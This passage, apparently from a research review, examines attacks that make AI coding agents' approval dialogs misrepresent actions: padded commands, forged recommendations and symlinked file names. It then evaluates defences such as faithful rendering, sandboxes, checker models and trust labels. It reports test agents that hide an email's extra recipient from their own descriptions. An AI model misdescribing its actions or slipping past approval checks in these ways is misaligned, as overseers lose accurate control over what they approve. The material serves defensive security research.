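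Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.32 list no link warning, but release notes can omit security changes, so they do not settle the matter. Version 2.1.42 came out on 13 February, the day before Wiz's report. Version 2.1.49, released on 19 February, added a reason to certain prompts about unsafe paths that had previously given none. An earlier version might therefore have detected the link without explaining it to the user. That would fit both companies' accounts, but neither has said it happened.

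Anthropic's statement covers only the dialog for its editing tools, whereas SymJack used a shell copy command. Adversa AI also found no link warning for the agent's configuration files until version 2.1.129. The date matters little to the argument about responsibility, because the part of Anthropic's February reply that Wiz quotes does not mention a warning and relies entirely on the user's trust and approval.

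Anthropic has made further changes since July. On 30 October it added a setting that blocks Claude Code's file tools from writing outside the working folders in every permission mode. This would stop a GhostApproval write if the tools resolve links before checking, which Anthropic does not specify in the release note. The setting does not cover shell commands or files inside the project, so SymJack could still succeed. On 9 November, Anthropic extended its path checks to copy and move commands that include the program's full location, such as `/bin/cp`. Anthropic does not announce a new policy on misleading dialogs in these notes.

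### CWE-451

The researchers' best support from outside the dispute is *CWE-451*, an entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of the kinds of mistakes that make software insecure. The entry, last revised on 28 October 2026, covers an interface that "does not properly represent critical information to the user", which allows the information or its source to be hidden or faked.

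Several of the forms of interface misrepresentation that MITRE lists match attacks on approval dialogs. "Visual truncation" includes using blank space to push a warning sign out of view. An "incorrect indicator" gives the user false information about a dangerous operation. In one of MITRE's examples, a dialog asking permission to use a file displayed the wrong file name because the program had removed control codes from the displayed name but not from the real one.

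A catalog entry does not establish whether a particular product has a vulnerability or who must fix it. MITRE advises checking for a more specific entry before using this one, which it says should be split up. That may be one reason Amazon's and Cursor's records mention only the links.

Vulnerability records for the open-source agent OpenClaw provide a clearer precedent. OSV's *CVE-2026-53829* (2026) applies CWE-451 to an approval dialog that cut off the end of very long commands. Corgea's *OpenClaw* explains that the approver could see a harmless beginning while the software kept and ran the full command. An earlier record, MITRE's *OpenClaw macOS deep link confirmation truncation can conceal executed agent message* (2026), applies the same classification to a confirmation that could hide part of a message to the agent.

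These records also show that an attack can be a vulnerability even if it requires the user's approval. The standard severity score has a field for how much the user must do, so the need for a click can lower a flaw's severity. OSV's record marks the dialog attack as needing the user's active participation and still scores it 8.5 out of 10.

### Three cases

#### A command visible after scrolling

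Anthropic's argument is strongest for the padded command in the Lies-in-the-Loop attack, because the dialog contained the command and a user who scrolled up and read everything could have refused it. CWE-451 still applies because the attacker moved the critical information out of view, and an interface can be defective even if a careful user could have avoided the harm.

How carefully users should be expected to read a dialog depends on whether they can tell that some of it is hidden. A user has much more reason to scroll after seeing a clear notice that forty lines are hidden than after seeing what looks like a complete security report. Even if the user deserves some of the blame, asking for more care is a poor way to prevent the attack, because each user would have to read every long prompt to the end, while the vendor can fix the display once for everyone.

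OpenClaw's shortened commands looked similar but were a different problem. The dialog omitted the dangerous part, so scrolling would not have revealed it.

#### A command shown in full with a false reason

In the forged-comment attack, the user could have refused to install an unfamiliar package, so part of Anthropic's argument holds. But reading the dialog more carefully would not have exposed the false claim that a maintainer had recommended it.

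The user here knows what command will run, which meets Adversa AI's first requirement for consent, but the context is false, so the second is not met. Taken literally, that second requirement would make a vendor responsible for every convincing lie on the internet. Kumar's definition of loopjacking avoids this problem by excluding cases where someone is persuaded to approve a harmful action that the dialog shows in full.

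A narrower rule would hold the vendor responsible for what its own software states. Users can judge for themselves whether to trust a stranger's README that recommends a package, but if the agent's dialog attributes the recommendation to a maintainer, they reasonably assume that the agent checked. CWE-451 arguably covers this, since it includes faking the source of information, but the underlying mistake is the model's misreading of the text. A vendor could therefore accept that there is a flaw without agreeing that it is in the dialog.

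#### A file name that hides the real target

When a dialog names `project_settings.json` but the write goes to the user's login keys, the user can't discover this by reading the dialog, however carefully. A suspicious developer could check the folder for links before approving, but the dialog gives them no reason to. The objection that the user should have read the dialog therefore does not apply, and CWE-451 fits closely because the interface displays the wrong target.

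The argument from folder trust has some force when the target is inside the project, because the user accepted the project's contents. It is much weaker when a link leads to private files elsewhere, since trusting a folder does not ordinarily mean letting it rewrite files outside it. For the argument to hold, the trust prompt also has to explain what the user is accepting. Adversa AI found that, from version 2.1 on, Claude Code's trust dialog no longer included an earlier warning about MCP servers, even though trusting a project could start them.

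Anthropic rejected both reports about links. However, newer versions of Claude Code look up the real location before asking for approval, and they warned the user about it in most of the cases the researchers tested.

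## Dialogs built from the real action

Looking up a link's real destination before asking for approval corrects one line of a dialog. Faithful rendering is a more general fix, in which software outside the agent's control generates the whole dialog from the real action and shows the facts relevant to security. Designers of digital signatures and payment systems have worked on this problem for decades, and agent developers can learn from their methods and failures.

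### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a particular file. But the signer sees only what a viewing program displays. If that program hides or changes something, the signature is still valid for content the signer never saw. Security researchers call the requirement that the displayed and signed content match "what you see is what you sign", and Weng cites work from as early as 2002 on attacks against it.

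The usual remedy is a trusted path, a protected channel for showing the user a request and collecting their answer. Untrusted software cannot add to what the channel displays, cover it, or answer in the user's place. Hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, rely on a trusted path. A secure chip sends the transaction's details directly to the device's own screen, where malicious software on the owner's computer cannot alter them.

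European payment rules bind each approval to a specific amount and payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the approval code, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026).

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by changing what its staff saw when they approved a transaction. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three people's signatures, and the signers used a website called Safe{Wallet} to review each transaction. The attackers broke into a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and used it to add malicious code to the website.

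The code behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer from this wallet, the code replaced it with a different operation, sent that operation to the signer's own wallet for signing, and then restored the original details on the website. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the staff saw what looked like a routine transfer to the intended destination. The operation they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet.

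The blockchain executed exactly what the signers had signed, so binding didn't fail, and a hash of the transaction would also have matched. The failure was in the display. Three reviewers were no better than one because they all relied on the same compromised website.

According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the hardware device. Those details might not have helped much. Rivas and colleagues show that a device able to display this kind of message would have shown a long code that few people can read, and an operation type of 1 instead of the 0 used for an ordinary transfer. The 1 might not have stood out, because Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction of that type the month before.

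A trusted screen therefore protects people only if it shows the action in terms they can understand. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can make only a few kinds of transfer, so that a device can describe each one plainly. They also suggest a separate service that checks signed transactions against fixed rules. This check would not depend on anyone reading the screen.

### Consent Integrity

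Weng applies these ideas to agents in a property called Consent Integrity. A system has it if four conditions hold for every consequential action A:

1. The person sees R(A), a description that a trusted program, the mediator, computes from A itself and not from the agent's narration.
2. R(A) includes the security-relevant facts of A, even if the command is encoded.
3. The request and the answer travel over a trusted path.
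4. No action other than A executes under the approval.

In the earlier notation for approval dialogs, the display changes from D = f(A, N) to D = R(A). The agent can still explain itself, but the mediator labels the explanation as untrusted and doesn't use it to compute anything.

This is harder for agents than for wallets. No program can work out the effects of every shell command, so no real system can fully meet the second condition.

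Weng therefore defines a weaker version that depends on the analyzer, the part of the mediator that interprets commands. The display must include every relevant fact that the analyzer can reliably extract. If the analyzer can't classify an action, the display must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. If an attacker disguises a command so that the analyzer can't classify it, the dialog then shows a warning instead of a clean description.

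The goal is to prevent all silent approval bypasses, in which a security-relevant action runs even though the mediator neither showed the relevant fact nor flagged the action.

### From command to dialog

Weng's design handles a command in six steps:

1. The mediator intercepts the command before it runs. The operating system must leave the agent no other way to act.
2. The analyzer removes padding and undoes common encodings, repeating this if one encoded command contains another. It then looks for dangers such as sending data over the network or reading passwords.
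3. If the command runs a local script, the analyzer reads the script and looks for the same dangers. It also remembers where files came from, so running a downloaded file counts as running code from the network.
4. The mediator writes the description. It asks the person only if it has found a danger or cannot inspect the action.
5. It ties the approval to a hash of the exact action.
6. It executes the action only if the hash still matches.

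The prototype implements the analysis, the description and the hash check in about 500 lines of Python. It does not implement the interception or the trusted path, and both are essential. An agent that can run a command some other way never triggers the dialog, and an agent that can draw over the dialog can replace a truthful description with a false one. The tests used a program that described a harmless action while attempting a harmful one, and did not include any commercial agent.

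Reading the script catches what a hash of the command's text misses, but the record of where files came from is incomplete. The analyzer treats a program the agent built locally as trusted, even if the build included a malicious package from elsewhere.

### Two tests on outside collections

The prototype identified the danger in 17 of the 22 attacks that Weng wrote or adapted for the study, and marked the other five uninspectable. Weng gives this result little weight because the same person wrote the analyzer and the test. An earlier version got a perfect score on its own test but missed common abuses.

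The better evidence comes from two public collections. GTFOBins catalogs ways to misuse ordinary programs, for example to read protected files or gain higher privileges. Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands, of which 10.0% passed without a prompt. The second, tldr-pages, contains examples of normal use. Of its 28,798 commands, 95.9% raised a prompt, and the analyzer marked 87.0% uninspectable.

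Here are the results for 100 commands of each kind, rounded:

| What the mediator did | 100 abuses | 100 normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, and named a danger | 30 | 9 |
| Asked, and marked the command uninspectable | 60 | 87 |
| Let the command run without asking | 10 | 4 |

The "uninspectable" mark appeared more often on normal commands than on abuses, so in these tests it gave people no reason to be more suspicious. A named danger appeared about three times as often on abuses as on normal commands, so it was more informative. Some prompts about normal commands were appropriate, because the collection includes commands that delete files or need special privileges.

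The 95.9% figure probably overstates how often a developer would see a prompt. The collection has about four examples for each of 6,503 tools, so an obscure program counts as much as Git, while most developers use a few tools over and over. The result is still bad for a design meant to let harmless actions through without asking.

### The list of trusted tools

The mediator lets tools on a trusted list run without a prompt unless it finds a danger. All 133 silent passes in the abuse test involved tools on this list. Of these, 85 wrote to temporary folders, which the analyzer did not count as outside the project. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that would do harm only when a later command used them.

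The list also explains most of the excess prompts. The analyzer marked 83.4% of the normal commands uninspectable only because their tool was not on the list. Adding tools would reduce the prompts but let more abuses through.

The published figures give rough limits on this trade-off. If the list included every tool and the analyzer still caught every danger it now identifies, the prompt rate on normal commands would fall at best to 12.5% (95.9% − 83.4%). At worst, every abuse now marked uninspectable would pass without a prompt, along with the 10% that already do.

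| Tools on the list | Silent passes per 100 abuses | Prompts per 100 normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0 | About 100 |
| Those in the test | 10 | 96 |
| All | Up to 70 | At least 13 |

Only the middle row is a measurement. Abuses and normal commands also aren't equally common in real use. If one command in a thousand were an abuse, the tested list would produce roughly a thousand prompts for each abuse it caught.

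A better analyzer can improve one side of the trade-off without making the other much worse. When Weng extended the prototype to recognize more writes outside the project and more ways of reading passwords, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands before they run cannot avoid the trade-off, and suggests also observing programs as they run.

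### Tools with fixed arguments

Mediation is much easier when an agent's tools take a known set of arguments, such as a recipient, an amount or a file. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway for such tools that runs on a separate computer. It rejects unexpected arguments and generates an approval card from the call itself. The card lists every recipient in its title, makes invisible characters visible, and puts the agent's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

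In one test, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent added a blind copy to the attacker but left it out of its own description of the email. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all accepted the email when they saw only that description, and all refused it when they saw the card.

The researchers also replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo, with an agent that always claimed to be doing what the user wanted. A simulated approver compared what it saw with the user's task. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% of the time when it saw the card. The attacks that still succeeded with the card used actions that the gateway's policy allowed without asking for approval.

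This approver compared every detail perfectly, which no person does. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever one was on the screen, and for that approver the attack success rate stayed at 54% with the card. Removing the explanation reduced the rate to 5%. Labeling the explanation as untrusted may therefore not be enough for people who read it first because it is easier.

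A card can also show too little. When it showed only the payee and amount, as some payment confirmations do, 20% of attacks succeeded against an approver that sometimes missed details, compared with 6% for the full card. The agent described its actions honestly in these tests, so the difference came from emails whose text or extra recipients the shorter card omitted.

The study had no human participants, so it measured how much information each display contains but not how many people would use it. Of the ten agent frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues examined, only OpenClaw came with a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of what it shows. The other frameworks with structured arguments leave the display to the agent's developer. In a test of MCP's feature for asking users questions, the request to pay 10 units to one account was identical to the request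 to pay 10,000 to another.

Even a complete card describes only one action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. In the gateway tests, an attacker could split a large payment into pieces too small to need approval. This always worked until the researchers also limited the total.

### Confirmation on a separate device

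The gateway sends its card to the user's phone, where the user approves with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device. The agent can't reach the phone, so it can't answer for the user. This moves the approval to a trusted path, but the phone must also get its text from a trustworthy source, because an agent that writes the text can show the user the same false description there.

Kodathala and colleagues tested what the phone contributes by comparing its card with an identical one on the agent's own computer. The phone made no measurable difference. Results matched in 137 of 140 combinations of attack scenario and simulated approver, and the other three differed because only the phone version offered to allow similar actions in the future.

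That is weaker evidence against phones than it appears, because the researchers never tested the situation where a phone is most useful, when the attacker can tamper with the computer's display. A phone also produces a signature that an outsider can check later, which could settle a dispute about what the user approved.

When a user approves an action by phone, the passkey signs a code derived from the action but does not display the action, so the user depends on the web page that shows the card. Attackers who took over the gateway's website could show one action and have the phone sign another, as in the Bybit theft, but the agent alone could not.

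In Weng's design, too, the trusted path is stronger when it is farther from the agent. Weng considers it weakest in a plain terminal on a shared computer and strongest on a separate channel.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox can limit damage without interpreting the command, so it avoids part of Weng's trade-off. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that lets commands change files only in folders the user allows and connect only to approved servers. These limits also apply to any scripts and programs that a command starts.

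Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. An agent with open network access could send out private keys, and one with access to every file could change the system and escape the network limits. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. The company gives no figure for attacks stopped, so the 84% is better evidence of convenience than of security.

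When a sandboxed command tries to reach a new server, the user still decides whether to allow it. A program outside the sandbox displays the request, which can be accurate because the program detects the real connection. However, the server's name does not show what the command will send there.

Approved servers can leak data too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted network paths and at trust boundaries led Anthropic to revise its designs. Anthropic says many of its most surprising security failures occurred in this kind of containment, where it has also put the most engineering effort.

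Actions meant to affect the outside world, such as sending an email or merging a pull request, must cross the boundary, so they still need a dialog or a fixed rule.

### A second model as the checker

A second model can also review each action, either before the person sees it or, as in Claude Code's auto mode, in the person's place. Its checker makes a quick decision about every action and reasons at length only about those it flags. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the output of tools.

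This keeps false narration and most planted text away from the checker, but not text that the agent copied into a command, so an attacker could still try to address the checker there. The checker also loses the evidence it would need to tell whether a maintainer really recommended a package.

In Anthropic's early figures, auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested it on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because the checker did not review file edits. These tasks were harder than ordinary use, so the two miss rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic has also changed Claude Code substantially since then.

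The information a checker sees can matter more than the choice of model. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models, which refused 30% of attacks when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the card. Every model improved. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the card, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text instead of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate was about 2%.

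Adding the agent's false explanation to the card hardly changed the models' decisions, but it did change those of the simulated approver that believed it. These results come from a fixed set of 23 attacks. An attacker who could keep rewriting a request until a particular checker accepted it might do better.

### Approvals that lift a restriction

Some systems try to make most approvals unnecessary by labeling data. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label:

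T ⊔ U = U,

where ⊔ stands for combining two labels. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. For example, the agent may send an email only if the decision to send it came from trusted data. A planted instruction in a web page can't meet that requirement, however persuasive it is.

Reading one untrusted email would soon block most useful actions, so FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model. That model can pass the hidden text to a tool without reading it. It can also send a question with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no, to a separate model that has no tools. CaMeL also keeps untrusted text away from the planning model.

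Some tasks can't work this way. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a list that arrived by email, the planning model has to read the list. The system must then either block later actions or ask a person to lift the restriction. *RTBAS* (2025), another label-based design, waits for the user's confirmation when a call breaks the policy.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES by letting the agent ask the person either to approve each blocked call or to endorse the data, which changes its label from U to T. For an email with ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With the model o4-mini, the new system needed an average of 19.2 human decisions across the tasks it completed in a test run, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed nearly as many tasks.

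No attacks succeeded when Kolluri and colleagues tested their system on AgentDojo, but they assumed that a person would recognize and stop any harmful call that came from an injection. The labels guarantee that the system asks for approval, but not that the request is truthful or that the person answers it well. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could manipulate what these requests show, and they leave the design of the dialog to future work. They suggest displaying the labels and the data's origin, which an attacker can't change.

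An endorsement is harder to display faithfully than a single call because the ten actions do not exist yet when the person endorses the email, so no software can list them. If the email also contains text that the person can't see, endorsing it makes that text trusted too. The policy will then permit actions it would otherwise have blocked, without another dialog. One mistaken answer can therefore do more damage than in an agent that asks about every action.

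*APPA*, a system by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), reduces this risk by never letting an approval change a label. Its software shows the exact call to a person or another authority, and the answer applies only to that call. A deceived person therefore approves one harmful action instead of ten, but a legitimate list of ten tasks may again require ten approvals.

An attacker might also try to influence when an endorsement happens. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for describing agents in which an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data led the program to it. This stops planted text from removing its own label, but it doesn't help a person who endorses the wrong data at a legitimate point in the task.

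*Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that whatever raises the trust level of data must be outside the model's control and resistant to manipulation. A person is outside the model's control, but how well they resist manipulation depends partly on the dialog. If the agent writes the endorsement request, an attacker who can influence the agent can also influence the person's decision to raise the trust level.
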